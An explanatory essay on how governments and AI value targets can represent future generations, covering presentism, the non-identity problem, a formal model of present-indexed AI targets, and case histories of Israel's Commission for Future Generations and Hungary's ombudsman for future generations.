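# Representing future generations in government and in AI targets

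## Why future people have no say, and what it means to represent them

Future people are people who do not exist yet. Living children cannot vote either, but they can speak, and most have parents who vote. Governments make decisions about energy, debt, waste and much else that shape the lives of future people, who can take no part in those decisions. Since the early 1990s, several national and regional democracies, including Israel, Hungary and Wales, have set up public offices to speak on behalf of future people. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because most proposals for what a powerful AI system should aim at draw only on the values of people alive now, even though the system's effects could last longer than any parliament.

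The Giant Mine, a gold mine at Yellowknife in Canada's Northwest Territories, shows how the problem arises. Its operators roasted the ore to free the gold. Roasting also released arsenic as a gas, which cooled into arsenic trioxide, a poisonous dust that dissolves easily in water. In 1951 an Indigenous toddler died after eating contaminated snow, according to the legal blog Law in Action. After that the miners collected the dust and pumped it underground, expecting the permafrost to keep it frozen. About 237,000 tonnes went into 14 underground chambers and stopes (cavities left by mining), according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Arsenic trioxide and underground issues at Giant Mine*.

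The permafrost did not stay frozen, partly because the mining had exposed and melted it, as the American Ceramic Society's *Video: Giant Mine, a case study in mine remediation* explains. The last operator went bankrupt in 1999, and the Canadian state inherited the dust. Its current plan costs C$4.4 billion and should keep the dust frozen for at least 100 years, according to the news report *Canada advances plan to freeze Giant mine's toxic waste*. Officials chose freezing from 56 options. *The Remediation Project's Frozen Block Method*, by the same federal department, presents it as the best technique available while the search for a permanent one continues.

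A manager who was thirty in 1951 would be 105 today, and nobody who approved the present hundred-year plan will be alive when it ends. The 1951 decision protected the people then living in Yellowknife from dust that had already killed a child, so it was not obviously callous, but it left much of the burden to people who could not object.

### Why governments neglect such costs

In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) calls the bias of democratic laws towards people alive now "presentism". Political theorists usually give four causes for it. Voters prefer benefits that arrive soon. Politicians want results before the next election, which in most countries is three to five years away. Industries that would have to pay for a long-term policy lobby against it. And the people with most to gain from such a policy do not exist yet, so they cannot vote, campaign or protest.

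Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*, reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies, and the results are more mixed than the theory implies. In a British survey experiment, most people gave the welfare of later generations at least as much weight as that of their own, while in a German one, most people wanted the government to put present needs first. Finns accepted policies that would pay off in five to ten years, but their support dropped sharply when the wait was twenty to thirty. An American experiment on pension reform suggests that people's dislike of waiting often matters less than their doubts that the policy will work or that the government will keep its word. So a voter who cares a great deal about future people could still vote against a tax that would help them.

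The findings on elections and lobbying also conflict. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, yet members of the US House of Representatives become more likely to vote for environmental bills as an election approaches. Canadian local politicians showed no reluctance to invest in infrastructure when an election was near. Fossil fuel companies have worked hard to delay climate laws, but American utilities with a lot of renewable or gas capacity lobbied for one in 2009 and 2010 because they stood to gain from it.

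Democracies differ widely in how much debt they run up and how well they look after their forests. In *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*, González-Ricoy reasonably concludes that it is too quick to call democracy itself short-sighted, because something these countries share can't explain the differences between them. There is also little reason to expect the alternatives to do better. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, find no evidence that autocrats use their greater freedom of action for the long term.

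Future people are absent from every democracy, even one with patient voters and honest lobbyists. Democracies normally help people who have no voice by including more of them, but Thompson points out that this remedy can't work here, since future citizens cannot be citizens now. He adds that any system that adds up citizens' preferences is bound to favour the present, because only existing citizens have preferences to count. Future people may still do well under such a system, but that will be because the living happened to be generous.

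Many theorists think this is unfair as well as unfortunate, usually because they accept the all-affected principle, which says that a democratic decision should take account of everyone it affects. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, applies the principle to the voices of those affected "or at least" their interests. Future people can't speak, so only their interests can be considered. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non-Existence*, notes that this is a principle of justice, whereas democracy is about a people governing itself. The principle is also hard to apply, because nobody can list in advance everyone whom a decision will affect. Making influence depend on how much a person stands to lose would also conflict with giving each citizen an equal vote. These difficulties are real, but they also arise for foreigners who live downwind of a power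 station, and few people conclude that those foreigners' interests don't matter.

### The same gap in an AI target

An AI target is the set of values or goals that an AI system is built to serve. A present-indexed target is one that the designers compute only from the values of people alive when they set it. The best-known example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence do what existing humans would agree on if they knew more and had thought longer. In its simplest form a present-indexed target is a weighted sum:

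T(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(x), taken over every person i in L

Here x is an option open to the system, L is the set of people alive when the designers fix the target, vᵢ(x) is how good x is by person i's values, and wᵢ is that person's weight. The weights add up to 1. The system picks the option with the highest T.

Future people are not in L, but that does not mean they count for nothing, since living people care about them to some degree. Suppose that each person's values split into two parts, a stake of their own and a concern for those who come later:

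vᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) + cᵢ f(x)

where f(x) is how good x is for future people taken together and cᵢ is how much person i cares about that. Put this into the first formula and it becomes

T(x) = Σ wᵢ sᵢ(x) + c̄ f(x)

where c̄ is the weighted average of the cᵢ. The whole influence of future people now sits in one number, c̄, and the living supply it. Say that burying some toxic dust is worth 1 to each living person and costs future people 30, while a safer method scores 0 on both counts. The system will bury the dust whenever c̄ is below 1/30. It makes no difference how many future people there are or how strongly they would object, except so far as the living already care.

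Thompson's point about adding up preferences also applies to software. In 1963, the economist Stephen Marglin took it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of those "presently members of the body politic". Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that line as a warning to AI designers. Baum argues that anyone who wants an AI to follow a group's values has to decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them into one view (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the AI, since it needs the answers before it can start. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in many countries had to wait until men voted for it.

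Future people raise problems under all three headings. On standing, either they are included in the group or their fate depends on c̄. Baum expects that an AI that gives standing only to the present generation could produce an extreme injustice between generations, because the Earth should stay habitable for a few billion years.

Measuring the views of future people is harder, because designers can survey living people, watch what they do or even scan their brains, but can do none of this with people who do not exist. Someone available has to describe the views that the unavailable person would hold, as when a voter who cannot attend a meeting gives a proxy vote to a friend. Baum thinks the questions of who should get the proxy and how they should fill it in are difficult but familiar. Designers would still face measurement problems if they left future people out of the group. Baum cites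 a review of 41 studies of how people trade present gains against future ones, in which the annual discount rates run from −6%, where later gains are worth more than present ones, to infinity, where they are worth nothing. Some of that spread comes from what researchers asked about, but much of it seems to come from how they asked, so a designer could probably get almost any value of c̄ by choosing the questionnaire.

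Giving every present and future person an equal vote could hand nearly all the power over the system to the proxy who answers for future people. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that, if humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future people is about 10¹⁴, or some 10,000 for every person now alive. They advise treating such figures with great caution. If the designers accepted this one, the living would hold about a hundredth of one percent of the votes. Future people would hold the rest on paper, but they cannot cast them, so in practice those votes would belong to whoever fills in their answers.

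Mistakes in either direction may also be harder to undo in AI than in politics. People born after an election can vote in later ones and reverse some of their grandparents' decisions. Schmidt and Barrett mention the possibility that a very powerful AI would lock in whatever values it started with, in which case people born later could not change them.

### What makes someone a proxy

In 1983 the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren complained that modern democracies had no special institution to represent future people. Enough such institutions now exist for Rose to define the type and compare examples. Rose chose the term "proxy" because future people cannot take part themselves. A proxy can only represent their construed interests, meaning interests that it attributes to them and that they cannot confirm or correct.

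For Rose, a body must meet three conditions to count as a proxy for future people. First, its function must be to introduce the construed interests of future people into political decisions, regularly and across policy areas. A council that deals only with climate policy does not meet this condition, nor does one that meets ministers once a year. Second, an actor must accept the job and do it. The Israeli and French offices still existed in law after their posts fell vacant, but Rose does not treat an empty office as a proxy. The actor may also speak for other people, provided that future people get at least equal weight when interests conflict. Third, an audience must recognise the actor as standing in for future people and grant the actor access to the decision. Rose takes this condition from the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld, who holds that representation depends on an audience's judgment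 that this particular person stands in for the group.

For a public office, the audience that matters is the parliament or the government. The people who decide whether the proxy exists are therefore the same people whose decisions it is meant to contest, and they can withdraw their recognition when they tire of being challenged. The definition also describes only a role, so a bad proxy that misjudges what future people need can still fully meet it.

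Rose had public offices in mind, but the definition also applies fairly easily to an AI target. The proxy could be a person, a body or a program, and the audience would be whoever sets the target, which might well be a company.

### Nobody to appoint or dismiss them

Voters elect their representatives, can complain to them during their term, and can vote them out at the end of it. Future people can do none of this. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, regards seats in parliament for future people as a non-starter, at least on the standard meaning of representation, because future people could never hold their representatives responsible.

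González-Ricoy is less severe and compares future people to an unconscious patient. A doctor may treat such a patient without consent because protecting the patient's interests takes the place of consent. Perhaps protecting future people's interests could take the place of their authorisation in the same way. The analogy is helpful only up to a point. An unconscious patient has a medical history and a family who know what the patient would have wanted, and may recover and challenge the doctor's decision, whereas the proxy will be dead before future people can complain.

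Setälä distinguishes two ways of failing future people, negligence and misrepresentation. Decision-makers are negligent when they know, or could find out, what future people need but lack the motivation to act on it. Misrepresentation occurs when someone speaks for future people and misstates their interests, whether from poor judgment, ignorance or dishonesty. Claims made in their name can be close to undeniable (they will want a liveable environment), open to dispute (they will want to keep certain cultural values) or plainly immoral (they will want the empire back). Living critics can expose the worst of these claims, which Setälä considers a real but incomplete safeguard.

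The distinction matters because a proxy mainly addresses negligence. An official with a budget and a right to speak in parliament makes future people harder to forget, but can also misrepresent them, and with more authority than a politician who mentions grandchildren in a speech. Giving the official more power increases both the protection against neglect and the risk of misrepresentation. González-Ricoy cites the philosopher Anja Karnein's worry that such officials may use future people as a convenient excuse for neglecting their duties to the living.

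### The non-identity problem

Today's choices also affect who will exist, which creates what philosophers call the non-identity problem. Imagine that a government must choose between a cheap and a careful way to store nuclear waste. The choice shifts taxes, jobs and where people live, and so slightly changes who meets whom and when they conceive their children. A child conceived a month later is a different child. Derek Parfit, whose work made the problem famous, thought it plausible that after three centuries nobody living in the community would have been born under the other policy. Suppose a woman lives above the cheap store 300 years later, in poor health but with a life worth living. She cannot say that the government made her worse off, because she would never have existed under the careful policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* applies the same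 argument to climate policy. Tännsjö accepts the argument and concludes that major political decisions do not, in the ordinary sense of the word, affect distant future people, so the all-affected principle gives no reason to include them. He still believes that choosing the cheap storage would be wrong, but he thinks the explanation must come from a moral view, such as total utilitarianism, on which an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular.

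This probably limits a proxy only slightly. A proxy can't say that a policy will leave certain people worse off than they would otherwise have been, but can still say that whoever lives in Yellowknife in 2150 should have water they can drink. Tännsjö himself allows that one could redefine "harm" to include causing someone to exist below a certain level, although he regards this as a change in the language. A minimum of this kind also suits how little anyone can know about what future people will want. Thompson thinks it safe to assume that even remote generations will not want toxic chemicals, foul air and chronic disease, but much less safe to assume that they will want national parks. Beyond the minimum, a proxy increasingly has to guess, and it becomes difficult for anyone else to tell those guesses from the proxy's own preferences.

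It is hard to tell by reasoning alone whether these problems make proxies hopeless or merely imperfect, but several governments have tried appointing them. The offices they created had different powers and different fates. For each office, the question is whether an official whom future people could neither choose nor dismiss changed what living people decided, and did so for the sake of future people rather than the official's own aims.

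## Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 to 2006

Israel created one of the most powerful of these offices, but it lasted only one term. The idea came from Yosef "Tommy" Lapid, the leader of Shinui, a small secular-liberal party. In *The Success and Failure of Institutions for Future Generations*, Kopča (2024) writes that Lapid first wanted a separate public corporation with authority over both the government and the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Ministers would have had to consult it before issuing regulations that mattered to future generations. The governing coalition agreed only to a unit inside the Knesset that dealt with legislation. Lapid's bill had also defined future generations as people not yet born, but the final law left the term undefined, which probably made it easier for the office to gradually turn its attention to living children.

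The bill seems to have attracted little interest. When the Knesset's constitution committee discussed it in July 2000, the only members present were the chair and Lapid, according to the minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט* (Knesset, 2000). The committee's legal adviser was Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who became the first commissioner a year later. In the notes to the bill, its sponsors admitted that politicians sometimes please today's voters and hope that any trouble will become "the problem of another government or another Knesset". The Knesset passed the law in March 2001, when Israel had slow growth, high unemployment and a government of many parties. Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, had expected such conditions to make a strong office harder to create.

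### Choosing a commissioner

The commission's brochure, the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, printed the law in English. A commissioner had to be an Israeli citizen with a degree and at least five years' experience in one of the policy areas the office covered. Anyone who had been active in politics in the previous two years was ineligible. A public committee of six examined the candidates. Its members were three academics and the chairs of the Knesset's House, Science and Technology, and State Control committees. The public committee had to recommend at least two people, by a majority of at least four members. The Speaker then appointed one of them, with the House Committee's approval, for a renewable five-year term.

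Politicians kept a good deal of control over this process. They held half the seats on the public committee, the House Committee picked the academics, and the office's money came from the Knesset's budget. But the Speaker could dismiss a serving commissioner only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious conviction, and only after a hearing, so the office was easiest to abolish between commissioners.

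### Powers on paper

The law listed twelve policy areas: health, education, justice, demography, the economy, technology, science, development, natural resources, the environment, quality of life, and planning and building. The constitution committee could add more. Defence and foreign affairs were not on the list.

The commissioner could demand information from any body that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, inspects, including ministries, local authorities and state companies. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger security, foreign relations or public safety. Shoham later told the Knesset's House Committee that the power to demand information had mattered a great deal in environmental cases, according to the committee's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010).

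The office also had a right to give opinions. Knesset staff sent the commissioner every bill, and nearly all the regulations that came before committees. The commissioner decided which of them mattered to future generations, and committee chairs then had to invite him to the debates on those. A summary of his opinion went to the full Knesset with the bill, so members could not easily claim that they had not been warned, but they could ignore his advice.

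It is less clear whether the office could initiate bills. The commission claimed this power in its brochure, and Nira Lamay Rachlevsky, Shoham's former deputy, told Kopča the same. But the law provides only for opinions, reports, recommendations and advice, so Shoham presumably needed a sympathetic Knesset member to introduce any bill his office drafted.

### Delay as an informal veto

The commissioner's strongest power came from a scheduling clause, which required committee chairs to coordinate the timing of a debate with the commissioner and allow reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion. In the unofficial English translation, the commissioner appears to have had discretion over how much time was reasonable. This gave the commissioner a suspensive veto, meaning the power to delay a bill but not to vote on it or block it permanently. Designers could also build a suspensive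 veto into an AI system.

A delay did more harm to a bill late in a session. If the commissioner asked for four weeks to study a bill early in a session, nobody would lose much. If only three weeks remained, the committee could not finish in time, and the bill would have to wait for the next session, when its supporters might have lost their majority or their interest. If an election came first, the new Knesset would have to revive the bill or start again. A sponsor in a hurry would often rather change a clause than take that risk, so the commissioner could win the change without formally asking for time.

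Under the commission's own flow chart of the legislative process, a bill could go forward without a written opinion if the commissioner and the committee agreed on changes in advance. The World Future Council, a foundation that promotes such offices, argues that the commission had an informal veto over law-making, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*.

Shoham seems to have been wary of the power. He wrote that a commissioner who caused "uncomfortable delays" risked antagonising all sides. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) recounts that he therefore used it rarely, and then behind the scenes. Its effect is hard to trace, because a bill amended to avoid a delay looks much like one its sponsor amended willingly. In 2010 he acknowledged that people had still complained about the office holding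 up laws, and he said he would not mind if the Knesset repealed the clause.

### What Shoham did with a small staff

Rose counts four employees, but Shoham spoke of six posts, including his own, at a 2006 House Committee meeting, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006). Rose gives the office 15 out of 21 on an index of formal powers.

Shoham told the same committee in 2010 that the office had taken up 273 matters in five years, 93 of them bills. It submitted 145 position papers and opinions and made 73 recommendations on legislation. Kopča writes that the office initiated 93 bills that became law and another 73 that did not, but this is almost certainly a mistake. By Kopča's own figures, an average Knesset member got two or three bills passed in the same period. Shoham was fighting to save the office when he testified and would surely have mentioned 93 laws of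 his own, but he said only that he had intervened in 93 bills.

One of those interventions concerned the Mediterranean coast, where the office wanted rules for both development and conservation. Rachlevsky says the office got the first section of the Coastline Act to describe the coast as the property of the public and of future generations. Another concerned the assets of Israel Railways. Shoham called the dispute a very big war over 45 billion shekels, and said his office had made sure the assets would go towards developing the railway. He also sat on the steering committee for a new mandatory pension law, after bad forecasts had helped push the pension funds into deficit. He said his office had started the move in the Knesset to raise the retirement age.

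Shoham wanted the state budget to cover several years. He also wanted ministers to consider the long term when they proposed the Arrangements Law, a bundle of economic measures that accompanies the annual budget. By his own account, these demands brought him into conflict with the coalition's leaders more than once.

Most of the evidence for the office's influence comes from the two people who ran it. Anyone can check the wording of a statute, but it is much harder to know whether the railway would have kept its assets without the office. Avigdor Yitzhaki, who had dealt with Shoham as director-general of the prime minister's office and later chaired the governing coalition, said he had made little use of the office's work. He also wanted to close it, so he is no more neutral than they are. Shoham probably changed some laws, perhaps quite a few, but the 273 matters measure only how busy he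 was.

### Keeping options open

The commission had to speak for people it could not consult. It could either guess what they would want or leave them the widest possible range of choices, so that they could decide for themselves. Shoham defended his work in roughly the second way. He told the House Committee in 2010 that his job was to make members stop and consider whether there was a question they had failed to ask, not to tell them what to do. He thought a commissioner belonged in the large space between raw data and a political agenda.

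This approach is attractive because it requires less guesswork about what future people will want. A proxy can ask the state to keep a route free for a railway to Eilat by assuming only that people in 2100 might want one, without claiming that they will. The proxy also has less room to present personal tastes as the wishes of future generations.

Some of the commission's positions fit this aim well. People can build on an empty beach at any time, but restoring the beach afterwards is very difficult. Similar reasoning applies to open land, which the commission hoped to save by putting roads in tunnels, and to the railway's assets, which could be spent only once. The commission also proposed that the government not sign certain free-trade agreements until their effects on sustainability had been assessed, which would have postponed a commitment without ruling it out.

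The commission's work on education fits poorly with the task of representing future generations. Kopča reports that it tried to identify the ideal graduate of Israel's public schools and the environment that graduate should learn in, which comes close to deciding what sort of people the next generation should be. The commission also worked on school meals and pushed for a ban on advertising food harmful to children. These may well have been good policies, but they mainly served children who were already alive.

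Keeping options open is less neutral than it sounds. Leaving a beach empty preserves a choice for later people but takes one away from someone who would like to live there now. Nobody can preserve every option, since building a railway line uses land that could have stayed a field. Someone has to judge which choices are worth keeping, and Shoham did this for five years.

### Why nobody replaced him

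The commission stopped working in 2006, when Shoham's term ended, and any formal repeal came later. Some accounts say the commission ended in 2005, and Kopča dates its abolition to 2007, but the Knesset appointed Shoham in 2001, according to his publisher, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and the law set the term at five years. When the House Committee discussed the office on 30 October 2006, his term was over and he was on retirement leave. The post was still on the statute book in November 2010, but nobody held it.

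The October 2006 meeting concerned a bill by Yitzhaki to abolish the office. He was in a hurry because a new commissioner would have had a legal right to a five-year term. Yitzhaki accepted the principle of looking after future generations, but said the office cost five million shekels a year and produced too little. He also doubted that a retired judge was suited to the job, and promised a better law soon. Shoham answered that the office actually cost 2.3 million shekels and that the law did not require the commissioner to be a judge.

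The law called for a successor, but the Speaker never appointed one, even after someone petitioned the Supreme Court. This surprised Rachlevsky, since politicians who disliked Shoham could have chosen someone they preferred. She concluded that they objected to the office as well as to Shoham, and she called the argument about money an excuse.

She is probably right that money was not the main reason, because even Yitzhaki's figure is very small for a state. Teschner, of the Knesset's research centre, cites both cost and members' feeling that the commission interfered too much in their work. Rachlevsky also wondered whether the office might have survived if Shoham had spent less time in the media. Some politicians resented the attention he received and asked what right an unelected official had to speak for future generations.

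The most serious complaint was that the commissioner made moral judgments that elected members should make. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development quotes one member who accused the office of confusing facts with "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Yariv Levin, who chaired the House Committee and was sponsoring a repeal bill with Moshe Gafni, argued in 2010 that voters had elected him to represent an agenda, whereas a commissioner brought a personal one. If a forecast showed that Bedouin settlements in the Negev desert would spread unless the government acted, he said, one member might welcome that, another might look for a compromise, and he might see a threat to the country. He was happy to receive the forecast, but did not want an official telling him which conclusion suited future generations.

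Shoham hurt his own case at that meeting by remarking that his office had usually told committees that a bill was right but needed changes. Levin asked what "right" meant, and Shoham withdrew the word. He argued that he could only recommend, that members had always been free to overrule him, and that none of his opinions had ended up in the High Court. He offered to give up the power of delay and the title "commissioner" (*natziv* in Hebrew), which Gafni disliked partly because it reminded him of British rule. Shoham also said that the campaign against the office had started after a change of government and of Speaker, and came from people whose interests had suffered when he backed long-term policies. Levin replied that the problem was Shoham's assumption that he saw the common good and his opponents saw only their own interests.

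Levin's example is good and applies to nearly every forecast that a proxy might present, but his solution is weaker. He wanted the Knesset's research centre to supply the facts and members to do the rest. The centre worked only on request, as another member, Nitzan Horowitz, pointed out, so members who neglected the long term would decide whether anybody studied it. Levin agreed that the centre should be able to start work on its own initiative, but its researchers would then have to choose which bills deserved attention, which requires a judgment about what matters.

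Several Knesset members have since tried to revive the commission, but none had found enough support by 2024, according to Rachlevsky. A cross-party bill, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים* (2021), brought back Lapid's definition of future generations as people not yet born. Naama Lazimi's bill, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק הגנה על זכויות הדורות הבאים* (2023), went further towards meeting Levin's complaint. The head of a new council would set out the range of a decision's consequences, and would still choose which ones to describe, but could not take a position for or against the decision.

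## Hungary's ombudsman for future generations and the deputy who replaced it

From 2008 to the end of 2011, Hungary had a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. The commissioner was an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against public authorities, and could sue polluters and challenge official permits. Israel's commissioner could delay a bill but could not take anyone to court. Hungary's parliament then replaced the office with a deputy ombudsman's post, which has a place in the constitution but much weaker powers.

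### A deal between five parties

Baranyai (2008), in *Novel institutions relating to sustainable development in Hungary*, recalls that a "green ombudsman" came up during work on the country's 1995 environmental protection act, but the drafters left it out. A civic group called Védegylet ("Protect the Future") later took up the idea and drafted a bill in 2001 with the lawyers Boldizsár Nagy and László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court. Two members of parliament introduced the bill, but it needed a two-thirds majority and the main opposition party would not support it. A second attempt passed two committees in 2006, but the parliamentary term ended before the final vote.

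Tóth Ambrusné (2010), who worked for the office as a legal adviser, describes in *The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* how Védegylet won the support of all five parliamentary parties for the ombudsman in 2007. The Free Democrats wanted a cheap state and objected to another institution, so the deal abolished the post of deputy civil rights commissioner to make room for the new one. The main opposition party, Fidesz, liked the idea of an ombudsman with strong powers to investigate state authorities. All the parties also wanted to show voters that they could still cooperate, after the leak of a speech in which the prime minister spoke of withholding budget information before the 2006 election. Védegylet held a press conference straight after the parties' round table, which made it hard for any of them to back out. About 85 percent of the powers it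 had proposed survived.

Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in late 2007. By then Sólyom was President of the Republic and had the right to nominate the commissioner. Parliament turned down his first three nominees, and the parties complained that he had not consulted them. On 26 May 2008 Parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term.

### From a complaint to a court order

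Anyone could complain to the office, which could also open investigations on its own. It could not take up a decision more than a year old or one already under court review. Lawyers and scientists worked on each case together, and they could enter any premises and read any document without a court's permission. Everyone involved could comment on the draft findings before Fülöp issued a statement, which the authority or company had to answer by a deadline.

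His recommendations were not binding, but he also had hard powers, which decision-makers cannot ignore. If an official decision looked unlawful and threatened irreversible damage, he could seek its suspension. He could call on any person or company to stop harming the environment and, if the reply was unsatisfactory, ask a court to order them to stop. He could also appeal against environmental permits or join other people's court cases. Bandi writes in *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations* that the office could even "veto" official decisions. That is probably too strong, because Tóth Ambrusné says only that Fülöp could seek a suspension.

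Ministries had to consult the ombudsman on every draft law that affected the environment, but they sometimes sent him drafts too late or not at all. He could speak in parliamentary committees and in the full chamber, and could ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. The law also gave him a part in preparing Hungary's positions in the European Union (EU), but by 2010 the government had not sent him the papers he needed. This was a serious gap because 80 to 90 percent of Hungarian environmental law comes from the EU.

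The office had 35 staff, 19 of them lawyers, while Shoham had at most six posts. Its 2009 budget was 267 million forints, a little under €1 million.

### The caseload, a radar and a power plant

The office received 422 complaints between its start in 2008 and the end of 2009, according to its own *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010). It opened 271 investigations and finished 97 of them. It issued statements in 37 cases and found improprieties in 26. It also took part in 81 consultations on legislative proposals and suggested 17 new laws or amendments.

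Fülöp rarely used his strongest powers in this period. He joined three administrative court cases and one civil case, brought one himself, and never spoke in the full chamber. But Tóth Ambrusné writes that announcing an investigation was sometimes enough. If so, his powers affected decisions beyond those court cases, much as Shoham's power of delay may have done in Israel.

Fülöp's best-documented success concerned a military radar that the defence ministry wanted to build on Tubes, a hill by the city of Pécs. Complaints were arriving while his office was still hiring staff. The hill lies in the protected zone around the source of drinking water for Pécs's 160,000 people, and the office concluded that the plan broke the rules for such zones in many respects. But the Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled that a special military law took precedence over the rules protecting water. Fülöp then asked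 the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review, and the court annulled the construction licence. The ministry could in principle have applied again, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not be built on Tubes.

Local people had protested for years, so the office does not deserve all the credit. Still, its influence is much easier to trace here than in any of the Israeli cases, because the court was ruling on the office's application. Clean drinking water is also one of the few things a proxy can safely assume future people will want.

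The office was less successful in Szerencs, a town in the Tokaj wine region, where a civic group objected to a straw-fired power plant planned in the buffer zone of a World Heritage site. The office found that no authority had assessed the plant's effect on the heritage site, and feared that growing energy grass would damage the traditional vineyards. The supervisory authority rejected the office's recommendations, and a court sided with the authority. But the office had also found that Hungary was not applying the World Heritage Convention properly, and recommended a new law. The culture ministry agreed and invited the office to help write it.

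It is harder to say what future people would have wanted in Szerencs. They will inherit the climate as well as the vineyards, and straw is a renewable fuel. The office did consider the climate, since it questioned the plant's energy efficiency, but Fülöp still had to guess how much future people would value an old landscape relative to renewable energy.

In most cases he could avoid such guesses by relying on a 1994 ruling that the Constitutional Court made while Sólyom was its president. Under the ruling, the state may not lower the level of environmental protection it has already reached unless this is unavoidable for the sake of another constitutional right or value. Lawyers call this the non-derogation principle. For example, a Budapest district planned to allow denser building beside a crowded motorway where air pollution and noise already exceeded the legal limits. Fülöp objected, and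 the district dropped the plan and ordered an impact assessment. The principle is clear and does not depend on a proxy's tastes, but it protects the level of protection that people alive today have reached, even if that level is too low for future generations.

### The merger of 2012

Fidesz won the 2010 election and wrote a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. It took effect on 1 January 2012 together with Act CXI of 2011, which merged the ombudsman offices for civil rights, national minorities and future generations. A single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights now heads the combined office, with one deputy for future generations and another for minorities. A separate authority replaced the data protection ombudsman.

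Fülöp argued that environmental cases need experts from many fields, who would struggle to work inside a hierarchy. He also asked the Constitutional Court to review the merger. Krajnyák (2023) explains in *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights Ombudsman* that the new general commissioner inherited this challenge as Fülöp's legal successor and chose not to pursue it, so the Court rejected it. Fülöp resigned in 2012 because of the merger, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman* by the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary.

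| | Independent commissioner, 2008–2011 | Deputy, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | By the President of the Republic | By the general commissioner |
| Election | By two thirds of parliament, for six years | The same |
| Complaints | Investigated them and issued his own findings | Takes part in the general commissioner's investigations, which end in joint reports |
| Access | Any document and any premises, without a court's permission | Relevant documents in joint procedures |
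| Draft laws | Ministries had to consult him; could speak in committees and the full chamber | Can comment, propose laws and speak in committees |
| Constitutional Court | Could petition it himself | Can ask the general commissioner to petition it |
| Other courts | Could sue, appeal or join a case | Can initiate intervention in reviews of environmental decisions, but cannot sue polluters |
| Harmful acts | Could tell anyone to stop, then go to court | No such power |
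| Staff | 35 | A secretariat in the general commissioner's office |

Bandi, who became deputy in 2017, says the change happened because the constitution's drafters preferred one general office to several strong specialised ones. Krajnyák found no reason for the merger in the official notes to the constitution, but she cites the argument that separate ombudsmen might interpret the same rights in conflicting ways. The minorities ombudsman also became a deputy on the same day, which supports Bandi's explanation because a government that only wanted to get rid of Fülöp would not have needed to reorganise the whole system.

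Fülöp gives a different account in the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp* (2016). He says there was an attempt to abolish the office completely, and that hundreds of civic groups, religious organisations and some politicians saved the deputy's post. Neither Fülöp, who had lost his job, nor Bandi is a neutral witness.

The table suggests that tidiness was not the only reason for the merger. A merger required moving Fülöp's powers to the general commissioner, who did receive the power to petition the Constitutional Court. But nobody received the power to tell polluters to stop and then sue them. Krajnyák replies that Fülöp had seldom used these powers and that they partly duplicated the work of the environmental authorities. Both points are fair, but the same authorities had let a factory in Mohács exceed the noise limits for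 years until Fülöp intervened.

In opposition, Fidesz had liked the idea of an ombudsman who could investigate state authorities, but by 2011 it was running those authorities. It probably had no particular objection to representing future generations. A government that wanted fewer independent critics might well have merged the ombudsmen's offices, so the change could have been both a general reorganization and a way to reduce criticism.

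### What the deputies have done

Parliament elected Marcel Szabó as deputy in October 2012. He became a judge of the Constitutional Court in 2016, and Bandi succeeded him as deputy in 2017. Both had less power than Fülöp but a stronger constitutional basis for their work. Article P of the Fundamental Law declares that natural resources, biodiversity and cultural artefacts are the common heritage of the nation, and that the state and everyone else must preserve them for future generations. The old constitution had not mentioned future generations. Fülöp had urged the drafters of the new one to include them, and Krajnyák partly credits him for their inclusion.

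Article P has mattered most in the Constitutional Court. In 2017 the Court found that the state could not sell land in Natura 2000, the EU's network of protected sites, without a legal guarantee that the land would be conserved. The Court drew on a brief from the general commissioner and the deputy. The following year it struck down an amendment that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. Bandi had published an opinion against the amendment, and the President of the Republic used Bandi's arguments in the petition to the Court.

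Bandi's clearest success came in 2020. He proposed a challenge to changes in the Forest Act, the general commissioner filed it, and the Court annulled most of the disputed provisions. The Court held that the state manages the nation's natural heritage as a trustee for future generations, and must protect it even against the economic interests of people alive now. The earlier victories had more contributors, such as the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, which also supported the petition about wells.

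In June 2025 the Court annulled a provision of the Climate Act and ruled that Article P also covers the climate, as Bandi pointed out in *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye az Alkotmánybíróság klímatörvénnyel kapcsolatos 5/2025. (VI. 30.)*, from the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights of Hungary.

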